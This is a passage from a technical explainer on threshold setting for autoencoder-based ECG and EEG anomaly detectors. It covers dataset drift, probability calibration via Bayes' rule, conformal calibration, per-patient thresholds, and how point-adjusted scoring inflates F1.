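- **Electrode position.** Swapping the two arm electrodes turns lead I upside down. Fayn and Rubel (2020), in *False Alarm Reduction in Self-Care by Personalized Automatic Detection*, count misplaced electrodes among the most important causes of false alarms when people record their own ECGs.
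- **Heart rate.** Nagarajan and Polachan stretched or squeezed every segment to 300 samples. A QRS complex of 0.1 seconds fills 30 of them at 60 beats per minute and 60 of them at 120. A healthy QRS complex therefore looks twice as wide during exercise, as it might in a conduction disturbance.
- **Age.** Healthy children often have inverted T waves in some chest leads. An autoencoder that has seen only adults may reconstruct those waves as upright.
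- **Activity.** Movement raises the error by adding noise, and a threshold from recordings made at rest doesn't allow for it.

Results from a supervised classifier suggest how much accuracy can drop on new patients. *Topological Data Analysis for Arrhythmia Detection through Modular Neural Networks* (2019) describes the classifier, which includes an encoder trained on normal beats. Its accuracy fell from 98% in validation to 90% on patients it had never seen. It did worst on patients whose normal beats were hard to recognize.

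### Carrying one threshold to another dataset

Few researchers fix a threshold on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another, but Jang, Kim and colleagues (2021) did so in *Unsupervised feature learning for electrocardiogram data using the convolutional variational autoencoder*. They trained a VAE on about 596,000 ECGs, each 8.2 seconds long, from 1,278 intensive care patients in South Korea. They chose a threshold of 0.45 because it gave the highest F1 on 10,646 labelled ECGs from a hospital in Shaoxing, China, then applied it to 1,082 ECGs from MIT-BIH databases.

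The AUC was 0.85 on the Shaoxing data and 0.84 on the MIT-BIH data, but the F1 score, averaged over the normal and abnormal classes, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. At the old threshold, the detector caught only 53% of the arrhythmias in the MIT-BIH data. The scores still ranked abnormal data above normal data almost as well as before, but the threshold was now too high. Drift can therefore cause missed disease as well as false alarms, and missed disease is harder to notice because no alarm sounds.

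The fall in F1 has at least two possible causes. The reconstruction errors may have shifted because the machines and patients were different. The share of abnormal ECGs also rose from 28% to 50%, and the threshold with the best F1 is generally lower when anomalies are more common, so 0.45 might no longer have been the best choice even if the errors had not changed. The AUC of 0.84 may partly reflect differences other than heart rhythm, because the normal and abnormal MIT-BIH samples come from separate collections.

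Jang and colleagues also compared the VAE's codes for intensive care patients with its codes for people who had a routine check-up at the same hospital. The two groups formed separate clusters. The check-up ECGs came from a different make of machine, so either the patients' health or the equipment could explain the separation. A threshold moved from one department to the other would have to work despite both differences.

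### Why an error is not a probability

A reconstruction error of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of disease, and doubling the error does not double the chance. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability, because autoencoders can copy some unfamiliar inputs well. A probability is calibrated if, among recordings given a value of 20%, about 20% are abnormal.

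Turning an error s into such a probability takes three further pieces of information: how common that error is among normal recordings, f_normal(s), how common it is among abnormal ones, f_abnormal(s), and the share π of recordings that are abnormal. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(abnormal | s) = π × f_abnormal(s) / (π × f_abnormal(s) + (1 − π) × f_normal(s))

Suppose a reconstruction error of 0.03 is ten times as common among abnormal recordings as among normal ones. In a test set where half the recordings are abnormal, a recording with that error has a 10/11, or 91%, probability of being abnormal. On a wearable monitor where 1% of windows are abnormal, a window with the same error has a probability of only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or 9%.

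*A Personalized Zero-Shot ECG Arrhythmia Monitoring System* (2022) uses part of this calculation. For each user, the system fits one distribution to the errors of normal beats and another to the errors of artificially generated abnormal beats. It uses these distributions only when a neural classifier is unsure about a beat, and assigns the beat to whichever one makes its error more likely. Comparing the two likelihoods directly amounts to assuming that half of these doubtful beats are abnormal (π = 50%). If 1% were abnormal, the rule would still flag a beat just over the dividing line, even though that beat would have only about a 1% chance of being abnormal. The result also depends on how closely the artificial beats resemble the user's future arrhythmias.

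### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration controls the false positive rate without assuming any shape for the error distribution and without labelled anomalies. It needs n normal recordings that played no part in training. To keep the false positive rate at or below a target α:

1. Compute the error of each of the n calibration recordings.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
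4. Use the k-th smallest error as the threshold, and flag any recording whose error is larger.

With 199 calibration scores and a target of 5%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. A new normal recording brings the number of scores to 200, and its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200 = 5%.

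The 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With a single set of 199 scores, the true false positive rate usually lies between about 2% and 8%. Low target rates require many recordings. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm of one of their detectors at the highest score among held-out normal data. With 199 scores, that would correspond to a false positive rate of 1/200, or 0.5%, the lowest rate this rule can guarantee. To average one false alarm a day on a healthy wearer, α has to be 1/8,640, which takes at least 8,639 calibration scores.

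The argument about ranks holds only if the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Scores from independent recordings of the same population satisfy this condition, but scores from windows of a few patients' recordings do not, even if there are thousands of windows.

Suppose the 199 calibration windows come from ten patients, 20 from each of nine and 19 from the tenth. Suppose also that errors differ between patients but are nearly the same across each patient's windows. The 190th smallest score then belongs to the patient with the highest errors. A new patient has a 1 in 11 chance of having higher errors than all ten, so the average false positive rate is about 9% instead of 5%. One new patient in eleven has an alarm in nearly every window, and the others have almost none. Real patients are less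 extreme, but record 228 came close.

Neighbouring calibration windows that share half their samples have similar errors, so 199 overlapping windows contain less information than 199 separate ones. A calibration set of thousands of windows may contain evidence from only a few dozen people.

One fix is to calibrate on a single random window from each of 199 patients. A random window from a new patient in the same population is then exchangeable with the calibration windows, so the 5% false positive rate holds on average across patients, though some will still get far more alarms than others. For a new hospital or device, the calibration recordings have to come from that hospital or device. This takes less work than retraining the network, but someone still has to confirm that the recordings are normal. The method also does not guarantee sensitivity, because a detector that gives anomalies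 lower errors than normal recordings can have the correct false positive rate and still miss nearly every anomaly.

### A threshold for each patient

Because so much of the variation in scores is between people, setting a separate threshold for each person can help a lot. In the earlier example of two invented patients, Anna's normal beats score 0.02 and her abnormal beats 0.04, while Ben's score 0.05 and 0.07. No single threshold separates normal from abnormal beats in both patients, but thresholds of 0.03 for Anna and 0.06 for Ben separate them without error.

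Fayn and Rubel make a similar comparison to find misplaced electrodes. They simulate how each swap of two electrodes would change a new ECG, then compare the new ECG and the simulated versions with an earlier reference ECG from the same patient. If a simulated version matches the reference better than the recorded ECG does, the electrodes were probably in the wrong places.

A personal threshold is dangerous if the patient is already ill when the monitor sets it. In the MIT-BIH data that Nagarajan and Polachan analysed, records 118, 124 and 214 contain no normal beats, and most of their beats show bundle branch block. A monitor that took the first few minutes as its baseline would treat the disease as normal and raise no alarm for it.

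A high baseline can also hide new problems. Suppose a patient's everyday beats have an error of 0.06 because of an old conduction disturbance, and the personal threshold is 0.07. A new kind of abnormal beat with an error of 0.065 raises no alarm, although that error is well above a threshold suited to most healthy people. If the monitor keeps updating the baseline, a disease that worsens slowly can raise the threshold along with the error.

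A cautious design would use two thresholds. One, set from recordings of many healthy people, would show whether the patient's baseline is unusual. The other, set from the patient's own recordings, would detect changes from that baseline. A doctor would have to review the baseline before the monitor relied on it. The personal threshold also needs recordings of the patient's usual activities, because one set from ten minutes of sitting still will be too low when the patient climbs stairs.

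### Scoring rules that flatter a detector

Even with a fixed threshold, a detector's measured score depends on how researchers count correct alarms. Many who work on general time series use point adjustment, which counts every moment of an abnormal stretch as correctly detected if the detector flags at least one of them. They reason that one alarm is enough to alert someone.

This convention can make random guessing look good. In a ten-minute EEG with one 60-second seizure, a detector that randomly flags each second with 5% probability has a 95% chance of flagging at least one second of the seizure (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). On average, it flags 3 of the 60 seizure seconds and 27 of the 540 normal ones.

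| | Counted second by second | After point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure seconds counted as detected | 3 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| False alarms | 27 | 27 |
| Precision | 10% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

The adjustment counts as detected 57 seconds that the detector never flagged, while each false alarm still counts as a single second. Long events raise the score most because a random flag is more likely to fall within them. For an abnormal stretch of five seconds, the chance of a random hit is only 23%. A paper that picks the threshold with the highest adjusted F1 on its test data makes its results look better in two ways, through the adjustment and by choosing the threshold on the data used for evaluation.

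Counting whole events is reasonable because a doctor needs to know whether the monitor caught the seizure, not how many seconds of it were detected. But false alarms then have to count as events too, for example as alarms per hour of seizure-free EEG. The random detector above has 27 false alarms in nine minutes of normal EEG, or 180 an hour.
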